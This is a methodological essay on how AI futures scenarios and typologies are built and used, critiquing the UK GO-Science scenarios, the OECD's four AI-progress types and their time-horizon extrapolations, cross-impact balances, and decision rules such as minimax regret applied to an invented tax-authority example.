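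The UK check kept 41% of its combinations. Ritchey puts the usual figure at between 1% and 10%, but even 10% of the UK's 32 combinations would be only about three, too few for five scenarios. He adds that models of the long-term future often keep a large share because developments decades away are hard to rule out confidently. For the same reason, a panel that rules out 99% of possible AI futures is probably overconfident.

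### What the vote selected for

The experts voted for five of the 13 surviving combinations. In its original account, GO-Science says the vote helped to find scenarios that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting", while *AI Scenarios 2030* describes the same five as those "judged most diverse and informative". These standards differ, since a future can be interesting because it is frightening or strange but still be of little use to a government department in understanding its choices.

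Voting is also an awkward way to get diversity, which is a property of the whole set. There are 1,287 ways to choose five combinations from 13. If each expert votes for the most interesting individual futures, the five winners might resemble one another. GO-Science scored the final five from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty, with a high score for access meaning more open:

| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
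|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Capability | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Applying Lazarsfeld's substruction to this table shows that no scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation, so a department can't use the set to test how a policy would work if countries cooperated closely.

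The other, less obvious gap is that the set includes no scenario with open access and high safety, or with controlled access and low safety. Both open scenarios have low safety, and all three controlled ones have high safety. An official who finds that a policy fails in the two open scenarios therefore can't tell whether the cause is openness or poor safety. A reader might also conclude from this pattern that open models are bound to be dangerous, though either the consistency check or the vote could have produced it.

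Some of the imbalance was deliberate, because the team wanted scenarios that would make policymakers uncomfortable and avoided largely favourable futures. It also worked quickly to supply material for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and people preparing for such a summit are likely to find dangerous futures more interesting than uneventful ones.

A computer could go through all 1,287 sets and pick out those in which every pair of scenarios differs on several axes, or in which no two axes always move together. The experts would then vote on whole sets. They would still decide what was worth a minister's time, but they could see what each choice left out.

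### A survey in place of a panel

A year before the UK exercise, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, applied a variant of morphological analysis to AI on a far larger scale. They used 14 dimensions, including how suddenly general AI arrives, how widely it spreads, and how countries compete over it. They calculated 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations, based on four conditions for each of four dimensions and three for each of the other ten. A full consistency check would have required 981 judgments.

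Kilian and colleagues doubted that one small panel could represent such a disputed subject, so they surveyed people at universities, AI companies and research groups. They got 79 sets of ratings for how likely each condition was and 42 for how large its impact would be. Respondents rated each condition separately. The researchers then averaged the ratings for each pair of conditions, grouped similar pairs with a clustering algorithm, and wrote scenarios from the groups.

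The survey collected a wider range of opinion than a workshop could, though the researchers acknowledge a strong Western bias. But averaging the likelihoods of separate conditions loses the information that a consistency check is supposed to provide, because two conditions can each be fairly likely and still almost never occur together. Respondents gave a fast take-off a likelihood of 45%, a decentralised spread of AI 49%, and a centralised one 38%. The average is therefore higher for a fast take-off with decentralised AI (47%) than for one with centralised AI (41.5%). Yet Kilian and colleagues describe centralised AI, which a small group discovers and keeps in a protected programme, as what would naturally accompany a fast take-off.

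The ratings can't be read as probabilities either. Respondents gave 42% to general AI arriving within 20 years, 66% to it arriving in 20 to 40 years, and 43% to it taking more than 40 years. Only one of these can happen, but the figures add up to 151%.

The researchers looked for connections by calculating correlations between the ratings. The ratings for race dynamics and the type of developer, for example, rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.993. This could reflect a real link between the two, or just that some people give high ratings to everything.

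### Cross-impact balances

Another method is to ask experts about the connections directly. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced cross-impact balances in 2006 and later wrote a textbook on them, *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*. ZIRIUS, his research centre at the University of Stuttgart, recommends this kind of method in its *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* for subjects that people understand only qualitatively and that are too complex to work out in their heads.

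A consistency check records whether two values can coexist. In a cross-impact analysis, experts also score how strongly each value promotes or hinders every value of the other factors. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains that these scores can come from published research, consultations with experts or estimates based on experience. A computer then searches for self-consistent combinations, in which each value has at least as much support from the other values as any alternative value of the same factor would.

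This made-up example has three factors: AI progress (fast or slow), investment (high or low), and legal restrictions on AI (tight or loose). A positive score means that the value on the left promotes the value at the top.

| | Fast progress | High investment | Tight restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | | +2 | +2 |
| **Slow progress** | | −2 | −2 |
| **High investment** | +2 | | −1 |
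| **Low investment** | −2 | | +1 |
| **Tight restrictions** | −1 | −1 | |
| **Loose restrictions** | +1 | +1 | |

The scores for slow progress, low investment and loose restrictions are the same with the signs reversed. The scores are based on the assumptions that fast progress attracts investors and alarms legislators, that investors lobby against restrictions, and that restrictions discourage research and investment.

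One possible combination is fast progress, high investment and loose restrictions. Fast progress gets +2 from high investment and +1 from loose restrictions, a total of +3, so the other two factors support it. High investment also gets +3. But tight restrictions get +2 from fast progress and −1 from high investment, a total of +1, so the combination is not self-consistent because fast progress and high investment together favour tight restrictions over loose ones.

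If restrictions are tight instead, fast progress gets 2 − 1 = +1, high investment gets +1, and tight restrictions still get +1, so each value now has support from the others. Of the eight combinations, only this one and its opposite (slow progress, low investment and loose restrictions) are self-consistent. A pairwise check might well have kept all eight, since any two of these values could plausibly hold together.

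This precision depends on the scores. Suppose the experts decide that lobbying affects legislators more than alarm does, so they change the score for the effect of progress on restrictions from 2 to 1 and the score for the effect of investment from 1 to 2. Fast progress and high investment now go with loose restrictions, and slow progress and low investment with tight ones. The two combinations that passed before now fail. Anyone who uses the method should therefore vary the doubtful scores and check which results stay the same.

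The self-consistency test also favours stable futures. Fast progress with high investment and loose restrictions fails the original test because legislators will eventually respond, but legislation can take years, so a typology that ends in 2030 may need to include such a temporary state. The test is better suited to finding where a set of pressures eventually leads than to describing the world on a particular date.

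Researchers have tested the method on climate scenarios that were already in use. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a set of emissions scenarios based on several storylines about how the world might develop. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, analysed them with cross-impact balances and found that the storylines varied widely in self-consistency and that the set underrepresented a carbon-intensive kind of future.

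The second finding matters more for typologies. A set of scenarios can be consistent in every case and still omit an important kind of future, and Schweizer and Kriegler list this among the basic problems of scenario design. They could look for omissions because they scored the connections between factors and then searched all the combinations, not just those the panel had chosen. Their result still depends on their scores, and another team might have found a different gap. The same kind of search could test the UK set. If a future with open access and high safety proved highly self-consistent under several experts' scores, its absence from the final five would be hard to defend.

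However, planners should not ignore a dangerous future just because it has a low consistency score. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that versions of cross-impact analysis without probabilities are a poor basis for assessing risk, where estimates should err on the high side. A combination that fails the consistency test can still have, say, a 3% chance of occurring, and if it includes a disaster, an emergency planner needs to keep it in the set.

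## Building types from rates of AI progress

Analysts can avoid most of this combining by choosing one trend and asking how fast it will continue. The OECD team did this, and readers can recalculate the figures that its extrapolations give for each type. *AI Scenarios 2030* also starts from rates of progress, but its lowest rate is a slowdown rather than a stall.

### How the OECD team worked

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research literature, interviewed nine experts and used standard foresight methods, such as mapping the forces that drive progress. They also extrapolated measured trends to make the types more concrete. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures reviewed the results.

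The nine experts included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. Eight worked at universities and one at the UK's AI Security Institute. The interviewers asked what the best AI systems of 2030 would do reliably, where they would still fail, and how much human help they would need. The experts expected abilities that matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues, but all thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Some could imagine superintelligence by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match humans even in several decades.

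The team chose people who knew computer science or robotics well. Their views are therefore better evidence about technical limits than about whether investors will lose patience or power companies will meet demand, and the types depend on those questions too.

### How the world gets to each type

In Progress Stalls, larger models and more training in reasoning stop producing gains, or developers run short of money, computing power or data. No major invention restarts progress. The paper's own evidence makes a complete stall look unlikely. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, accounted for more than a tenth of that improvement, and many other advances contributed. Progress would stall only if nearly all such advances stopped or no longer mattered.

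The Progress Slows scenario assumes that existing methods keep working but yield less improvement for the money. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used roughly 100 times as much computing power as the one before. If the gains shrink, investors become reluctant to pay for the next increase in computing power, which slows progress further. Training models to reason still helps with mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, but carries over poorly to other work.

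Progress Continues depends on developers continuing to scale up and overcoming many of AI's weaknesses in memory, learning and planning. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that training runs could use 10,000 times GPT-4's computing power by 2030. Such a run might need about 6 gigawatts of power, compared with the roughly 20 gigawatts that all data centres in the United States were using at the time. According to the same estimate, power shortages would start to limit growth around 2030, when the period covered by the typology ends.

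For Progress Accelerates, the team added major breakthroughs and AI contributing more and more to its own development. The evidence on AI's contribution was mixed in October 2025. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, programmers with AI assistants completed 26% more tasks. Another trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers by about 20%, although they believed it had made them faster. Even much faster programming might not speed up AI research if researchers lack the computing power to test their ideas.

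All four pathways also include investment, public attitudes and government policy, so the same change can be a sign of more than one type. Lower investment, for example, could lead to either Progress Stalls or Progress Slows.

### A profile for each type

Hobbs and colleagues described each type with the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI on nine human abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The abilities include metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own reasoning.

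| Indicator | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
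| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The scores for 2030 are hypothetical values that the team chose without a formula. They are whole numbers, so they don't show changes of less than one level. In Progress Slows, vision and robotics improve by less than that, so their scores are the same as if progress had stalled.

The OECD scores its four types on nine indicators with five levels each, which allow 5⁹ = 1,953,125 possible profiles. The four types are ordered so that no score falls from one to the next. This ordering follows from the assumption that AI's abilities keep their pace relative to one another.

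The experts' answers only partly fit that assumption. They expected slower progress in physical skills, which the profiles reflect. They also expected slower progress in metacognition and in solving problems outside narrow fields such as mathematics, yet in Progress Continues, metacognition and problem solving each rise by two levels, more than any other ability.

### How far the variants diverge

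Each type has two variants in which some abilities advance more or less than in the main profile:

| Type | Variant | Scores that change |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | AI as a Narrow Tool | Problem solving rises to 3 |
| Stalls | Simple AI Agents | Metacognition rises to 3 |
| Slows | Simple Robots | Physical manipulation and robotic intelligence rise to 3 |
| Slows | Socially-Limited AI | Social interaction falls to 2 |
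| Continues | Forgetful AI | Social interaction falls to 2; problem solving and knowledge fall to 3 |
| Continues | Digital-Only AI | Vision falls to 3; physical manipulation and robotic intelligence fall to 2 |
| Accelerates | Artificial General Intelligence | Physical manipulation and robotic intelligence rise to 5 |
| Accelerates | Superintelligence | Both physical scores rise to 5; all the others exceed 5 |

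For some users, the choice of variant can matter more than the choice of main type. A ministry planning for a shortage of care workers, for instance, would find little difference between Progress Slows and Digital-Only AI because robots are equally limited in both, while an employer of accountants would find them very different.

Even so, the variants stay close to the ladder. Five of the eight fit between two neighbouring types, and the two variants of Progress Accelerates sit above the top one. The exception is Forgetful AI, which is better than Progress Slows at five abilities, including creativity and vision, but worse at social interaction. No variant combines human-level problem solving with robots as limited as those of 2024, although the experts expected physical skills to lag.

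### From a doubling time to four curves

The extrapolations use the time horizon, at a 50% success rate. Hobbs and colleagues gave each type a rule:

- **Progress Stalls:** the horizon doubles once and then stays the same.
- **Progress Slows:** each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.
- **Progress Continues:** every doubling takes as long as it does now.
- **Progress Accelerates:** each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

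In the steady type, the horizon H follows the usual doubling formula, H = H₀ × 2^(t/d), where H₀ is the starting horizon, d is the current doubling time in months and t is the number of months since the start.

In the slowing and accelerating types, each doubling time is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio r, which is 1.3 for slowing and 0.9 for accelerating. The first doubling takes d months, the next rd, the next r²d, and so on. This is a geometric series, so n doublings take

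t = d(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = d(rⁿ − 1)/(r − 1)

Solving for n gives the number of doublings after t months:

n = log(1 + (r − 1)t/d) / log r

The horizon is then H₀ × 2ⁿ.

For software tasks, H₀ is 137 minutes and d is seven months. The paper's latest evidence dates from October 2025, 56 months before June 2030. At the steady rate, that is eight doublings, and 137 × 2⁸ minutes is about 585 hours. With r = 1.3, the formula gives 4.7 doublings and 58 hours. With r = 0.9, it gives 15.3 doublings and about 90,600 hours, or more than ten years of nonstop work.

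The curves separate slowly at first (horizons in hours):

| Months from start | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 14 | 4.6 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 28 | 4.6 | 18 | 37 | 66 |
| 42 | 4.6 | 35 | 146 | 947 |
| 56 | 4.6 | 58 | 585 | 90,600 |

After 14 months, the slowing and accelerating curves are only two hours apart, a difference that a measurement could easily miss. For example, METR (2026) lists an original estimate of 138 minutes for GPT-5, with a confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes.

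### What the published figures mean

The team took its starting horizons and doubling times from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which estimated them for several kinds of task, and applied the four rules to seven of these:

| Task | Starting horizon | Doubling time (months) | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 741 min | 2.5 | 1 day | >1 month | 1 month | >1 month |
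| Competition mathematics | 119 min | 2.9 | 3 hours | 17 days | >1 month | >1 month |
| Software | 137 min | 7 | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | >1 month |
| Driving without intervention | 93 min | 20 | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |
| Using a computer | 1.8 min | 4 | 3 min | 3 hours | >1 month | >1 month |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 min | 5 | 4 min | 1 hour | 14 days | >1 month |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 min | 6 | 3 min | 1 hour | 2 days | >1 month |

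In the paper, a "day" is 24 hours of human work and a "month" is 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours. Under Progress Stalls, for example, the 741 minutes for science questions double to 24.7 hours, which the paper gives as one day. The 24 days for software are therefore at least 576 hours, or 72 eight-hour working days. The paper describes Progress Continues in terms of tasks that take a person roughly a month. If that means a working month of about 167 hours, the steady rule reaches that length in the spring of 2029, a year before the typology ends.

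Recalculating the figures reveals a few other problems. The paper's text lists GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes, but its table lists 137, which matches METR's figure. The calculations evidently used 137, since doubling 217 would give seven hours for a stall, not four. The mathematics and website figures fit a start in early 2025 better than one in October. For driving, the steady rule gives 11 to 14 hours rather than a day, depending on which of these starting dates is used. The science entry for Progress Continues should presumably be "more than one month", as it is for Progress Slows.

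These slips barely affect the types, but the quality of the starting values matters more. METR warned that its results for individual tests were fairly noisy, and that many horizons were longer than the tasks it had data for. On the science questions, the best models did almost as well on long questions as on short ones, so nobody could measure their horizons reliably, and the 741 minutes are a weak basis for extrapolation. The driving horizon measures something different, because a car that goes three hours without help has completed three hours of much the same task.

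### Where the accelerating rule breaks down

When r is less than 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the total time approaches d/(1 − r). With r = 0.9, this limit is ten times the first doubling time. If the first doubling takes seven months, the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months, in August 2031.

The rule's predictions become impossible long before then. The 40th doubling would take about three and a half days, but METR needs at least a week or two just to test one system. Developers also need time to design and train new systems, and the formula doesn't account for that time.

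People have made finite-date extrapolations of this kind before. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* that if the human population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. When that date came, a little over eight billion people were alive. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster never really believed in an infinite population and used the equation to get attention. A formula that describes past growth well can still be unreliable for a period in which the causes of that growth will change.

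Hobbs and colleagues avoided the worst of this by ending their projections at mid-2030 and capping the time horizon at one month, beyond which they assumed it would no longer be a useful measure. Within those limits, the rule is a reasonable way to draw a curve that gets steeper. But the cap hides how far apart the types are. The uncapped results behind "24 days" and "more than one month" differ by a factor of 155.

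The 10% speed-up is also a guess, which the paper calls "relatively arbitrary". It estimates that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the one before, in 2034 if each took 3% less, and in 2037 with no speed-up. The steady rule reaches the one-month cap by August 2030, so 2037 must refer to a much higher target. All these dates fit a target of about 20 doublings, or tasks that would take one person more than 250 years, though it is hard to say what such a task would be.

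The slowing rule is much less sensitive to the percentage chosen. If each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, the software horizon in June 2030 is 86 hours, and if each takes 50% longer, it is 36 hours. Both are tasks of one or two working weeks. By contrast, raising the speed-up from 5% to 10% multiplies the horizon by 40, and any speed-up above 12.5% makes it infinite before June 2030. A planner can therefore put some weight on the number for Progress Slows, but should treat Progress Accelerates as a description of very capable AI without a meaningful number.

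### The case for and against using rates

The main advantage of these types is that people can argue about them precisely. A critic who thinks the slowdown is too mild can replace 1.3 with another ratio and recalculate the result in a minute. This would be much harder with a type that experts had chosen by vote. The rules also need only a starting value, a doubling time and an assumption about how the doubling time will change.

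But the "current rate" depends on the period over which it is measured. METR updated its software tasks in January 2026 and calculated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Over the same 56 months, a steady 131-day doubling time would take the horizon from 137 minutes to about 18,800 hours, or 2.1 years of non-stop work. An 89-day doubling time would take it to about 150 years, far beyond the OECD's accelerating curve. Analysts who accept the same measurements could therefore disagree about whether progress was continuing at its current rate or accelerating.

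When the team made its choice, METR's 2025 study, the source of the starting values, had already reported that the software horizon had been doubling about every four months since 2024. The seven-month figure covers a longer period, so it is less likely to reflect a short burst. But it gives a lot of weight to models from 2019 and 2020, which developers built very differently. A typology could deal with this by stating the period over which it measures the current rate, or by showing the steady type as a band between two rates.

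Using one rate for the whole period also excludes paths where the rate changes. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. If the software horizon doubled every seven months until the end of 2027 and then stopped growing, it would stay at about 30 hours, between the figures for Progress Stalls and Progress Slows.

The assumption of a common pace causes more trouble. The extrapolations give each kind of task its own doubling time, from 2.5 to 20 months, but each type then applies the same change to all of them. Under Progress Slows, science and driving slow down by the same proportion, though the likely causes are different. A shortage of checkable training problems might hold back reasoning without affecting driving. METR also pointed out that the automation of AI research, or of the whole economy, will probably depend on the last skills AI acquires,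 but a type that moves all skills together can't show which ones those will be.

The profiles and the extrapolations are only loosely connected. The task categories do not correspond to the nine indicators, and no rule converts hours into scores. A new measurement of the software horizon can therefore place AI on one of the four curves without showing whether the rest of that type's profile holds.

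The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of evidence on advanced AI, adopted the four types to describe how capabilities could develop by 2030. It kept the descriptions, pathways and historical parallels but left out the nine-indicator profiles and the variants, which show where abilities might diverge. The shorter version is easier to read. The report's use of the types is not independent support for them, because the two teams worked together and Bengio, who chairs the safety report, was one of the nine experts.

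The same chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that if current trends continue, AI will complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030, although its description of Progress Continues mentions month-long tasks. The projection assumes an 80% success rate, while the OECD's 24-day figure assumes 50%. GPT-5's horizon at 80% was only 26 minutes. Eight doublings would raise it to about 111 hours, or four and a half of the OECD's 24-hour days.

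## Writing scenarios from the types and testing decisions against them

A type's profile is a list of scores, and few officials can plan from scores alone. They need a scenario that starts from the present, explains how AI reaches those scores, and works out the effects on a particular field. *AI Scenarios 2030* leaves the last part to its readers, encouraging policy teams to use its general scenarios as a common starting point and ask, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?"

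### From a profile to a story

A fictional tax authority has to decide in 2027 how it will answer taxpayers' questions until 2035. It begins with the OECD's Progress Slows scenario, in which AI's language ability reaches level 4 out of 5 by 2030 but its problem solving and its ability to check its own reasoning reach only level 3.

The scenario needs a starting point and a causal path to the profile. It starts in 2027, when AI drafts the authority's written replies, while human advisers check the drafts and take all the phone calls. The writer can take the causal path from the OECD's account of a slowdown, in which shrinking gains discourage investors. AI becomes reliable on routine questions such as filing deadlines, but it often fails to notice when an unusual inheritance is too complicated for it.

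The next part is a turning point, an event after which the story could go either way. In 2028, AI gives 2,000 people the same wrong advice about inherited property, and a court has to decide whether the authority can still fine them for underpaying. If the court sides with the taxpayers, the authority brings back human checks on difficult questions. If it sides with the authority, managers have less reason to be careful.

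Finally, the writer works out the consequences. Suppose the taxpayers win, and by 2030 AI handles half of all questions without help. The other half are the difficult ones, and each takes an adviser twice as long as the average question did in 2027. The authority then needs as many advisers as before, which nobody could have inferred from the profile.

The writer should check each part of the story against the profile. In Progress Slows, for instance, AI's social skills reach only level 3, so the story shouldn't show AI calming furious callers better than experienced staff do. Just as the UK scenarios leave out new UK policy, the story should leave out the decision the authority wants to test.

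### Several scenarios on one trajectory

The tax authority could write a second scenario with the same AI and a different court ruling. The UK set does something similar on a larger scale:

| AI capability in 2030 | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Few people adopt AI, the economy gains little, and security measures contain most harms |
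| | Open Frontier | AI spreads widely, many workers lose their jobs, and security measures fail to contain many harms |
| Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | People stay involved in most tasks, new kinds of job appear, and the economy booms |
| | Transformation Economy | AI does most tasks without people, many lose their jobs, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | The economy grows substantially, many people lose their jobs, and developers racing each other neglect safety |

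Each of these outcomes depends on more than AI capability. The tax authority could buy equally good AI in the first two scenarios, but in Open Frontier it would probably face more false refund claims from criminals using freely available models.

The scenarios in each pair differ in several ways at once, including adoption, security and job losses, which is a weakness the 2023 set also has. Take-Off isn't paired with another scenario, so a department can't tell which of Take-Off's problems come from very capable AI and which come from the race between developers. Adding scenarios would help with both weaknesses, but each one takes time to write and read. A reasonable rule is to add one only if it could change which policy looks best.

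### Testing three policies against four types

Suppose the tax authority is considering three policies. It could recruit and train more advisers. It could run a pilot in which AI answers simple questions, with an option to expand the system later. Or it could automate by signing a long contract that hands most questions to AI. The table gives invented figures for the net benefit of each policy under each of the OECD's types.

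| Net benefit, € million (invented) | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit | 50 | 45 | 35 | 30 | **30** |
| Pilot | 20 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| Automate | −40 | 20 | 80 | 120 | −40 |

A cautious authority might choose the policy with the best worst case. That is recruiting, which brings in at least €30 million whatever happens.

But recruiting would look like a bad choice if AI took off, because automating would have brought in €90 million more. Regret measures this kind of loss:

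regret = benefit of the best policy for that type − benefit of the chosen policy

| Regret, € million | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit | 0 | 0 | 45 | 90 | 90 |
| Pilot | 30 | 5 | 20 | 50 | **50** |
| Automate | 90 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

An authority that wants to minimize its largest regret would choose the pilot. Under each type, another policy does better than the pilot, but never by more than €50 million.

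Both answers depend on which types are in the set. If the authority deletes Progress Stalls, the worst cases become €30 million for recruiting, €40 million for the pilot and €20 million for automating, so the cautious choice changes from recruiting to the pilot. The largest regrets become 90, 50 and 25, so the choice that minimises regret changes from the pilot to automating. This could easily happen in practice, because the UK set has no stall. An authority using the UK's three trajectories would therefore choose a bolder policy than one using the OECD's four types, even if both believed the same things about AI.

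Regret also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose a consultant proposes outsourcing the work to a large call centre, which would bring in €115 million if AI stalled and €10 million if it slowed, but lose €10 million or €20 million under the other two types. The pilot's regret under a stall rises from 30 to 95, which becomes its largest regret. Recruiting's largest regret is still 90, so the authority would switch from the pilot to recruiting. Outsourcing has a largest regret of 140, so the authority wouldn't choose it, but adding it to the list changed the decision. Analysts should therefore leave out options the authority could never take, such as one the law forbids.

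### Letting a model work out the consequences

Somebody has to supply the figures in such a table. For national economic policy, a model can calculate some of them. The Anthropic Institute's model of September 2026, for example, divides the economy into tasks. A scenario in it is a set of assumptions about AI and the labour market. Korinek and colleagues chose these values for 2030:

| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
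|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people actually use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of searching for a job in the other group of occupations | 17% | 8% | 4% |

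The last row refers to the model's two groups of occupations, cognitive ones (such as management, sales and office work) and all others (such as construction). A figure of 17% means that an hour of job-hunting in the other group is worth 17% of an hour in a worker's own group.

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of the economy's work that involves AI, which is 4%, 12% or 30%. In mid-2026 it was about 1.4%. The effect on productivity then follows roughly from

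productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of work involving AI × gain on that work

with the last term as a logarithm. For the substantial scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or about 3.2%, close to the full model's 3.1%. GDP rises by more than that because businesses also invest in more equipment.

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
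| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers get 45% of an economy that is 32% larger, and 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.6. Their total income is therefore almost the same as without AI, and nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital. Wages are 11.5% lower than without AI in cognitive occupations and 34% higher in other occupations.

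These results depend on the economic assumptions as well as on AI. The model assumes that each year, wages in cognitive jobs close half the gap to the level at which everyone would be employed, but economists don't agree on how fast this happens. If wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, unemployment among cognitive workers would be 2.6%, but their wages would be 42% lower than without AI. If wages adjusted very slowly, unemployment would reach 24%. A finance ministry planning unemployment insurance should therefore test its plans against at least two versions of the extreme scenario, one with fast wage adjustment and one with slow.

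The three scenarios also leave out some important combinations, because AI's power and its harm to workers always increase together. Korinek and colleagues tried one in which AI advances as in the substantial scenario but replaces workers as readily as in the extreme one, and businesses struggle to add capital. GDP is then 7.2% higher than without AI, but total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Protecting the incomes of cognitive workers would take 84% of the economic gains, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario, so by this measure compensating workers could be harder with weaker AI.

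The model takes the pace of AI as given. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the scenarios, suggests that self-improving AI systems would probably drive the extreme one. But the model has no such feedback loop, so it can't show whether one would occur. It also leaves out advances in robotics, financial crises, and the fall in spending that might follow mass layoffs. The last omission probably makes the extreme scenario's unemployment figure too low.

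A government can use results like these to prepare a different policy for each type, rather than one policy for all of them. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, Anthropic's policy framework covers possible US government responses to three scenarios with different levels of unemployment. This approach works only if officials recognise the type in time, and the model's three scenarios hardly differ until after 2027. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what evidence would trigger a change of plan. They suggest reconsidering plans that assume slow progress if AI independently completes software projects that last several weeks, or if it automates more than half of AI research. The tax authority could likewise decide in advance to expand the pilot once AI has answered 99% of a sample of tax questions correctly for six months.

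### Whether to assign probabilities

Neither of the tax authority's decision rules uses probabilities, so both can be used with the OECD and UK sets, which don't provide any. *AI Scenarios 2030* puts likelihoods outside its scope and argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. Sarma and colleagues argue more practically that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because such a war is plausible and would have enormous consequences.

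Governments can also change how likely each scenario is. Peter McCrory, an economist who co-wrote the Anthropic Institute paper, told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that people have some control over which future happens. A minister who hears that a take-off has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a new law would raise or lower that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to estimate how the chances would change under different policies.

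But a decision rule without probabilities gives a very unlikely type as much influence as a likely one. In the invented example, Progress Stalls changes both choices, whether its chance is 1% or 40%. Suppose the authority gives a stall the probability p and divides the rest equally among the other three types. The average benefits are:

pilot = 20p + (1 − p)(40 + 60 + 70)/3

automate = −40p + (1 − p)(20 + 80 + 120)/3

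Automating has a higher average benefit than the pilot only when p is below about 22%. Recruiting is the best of the three only when p is above 40%. The authority doesn't need a precise probability, because an expert who estimates 5% and one who estimates 15% would recommend the same policy. It only has to decide whether p is above or below 22%, though it might prefer the pilot even below 22% if it couldn't afford a €40 million loss.

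### What forecasters have said

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future, has collected probabilities for three types of AI progress by 2030. With slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all of those that take five days. With rapid progress, it outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people.

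Karger, Kuusela and colleagues conducted the survey with the institute between October 2025 and February 2026 and reported it in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave slow progress 45.0% and rapid progress only 12.6%. The public gave the three types 40.8%, 41.0% and 18.1%. Individual forecasts varied widely. For slow progress, the middle half of AI experts' forecasts ranged from 16.5% to 60%. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average.

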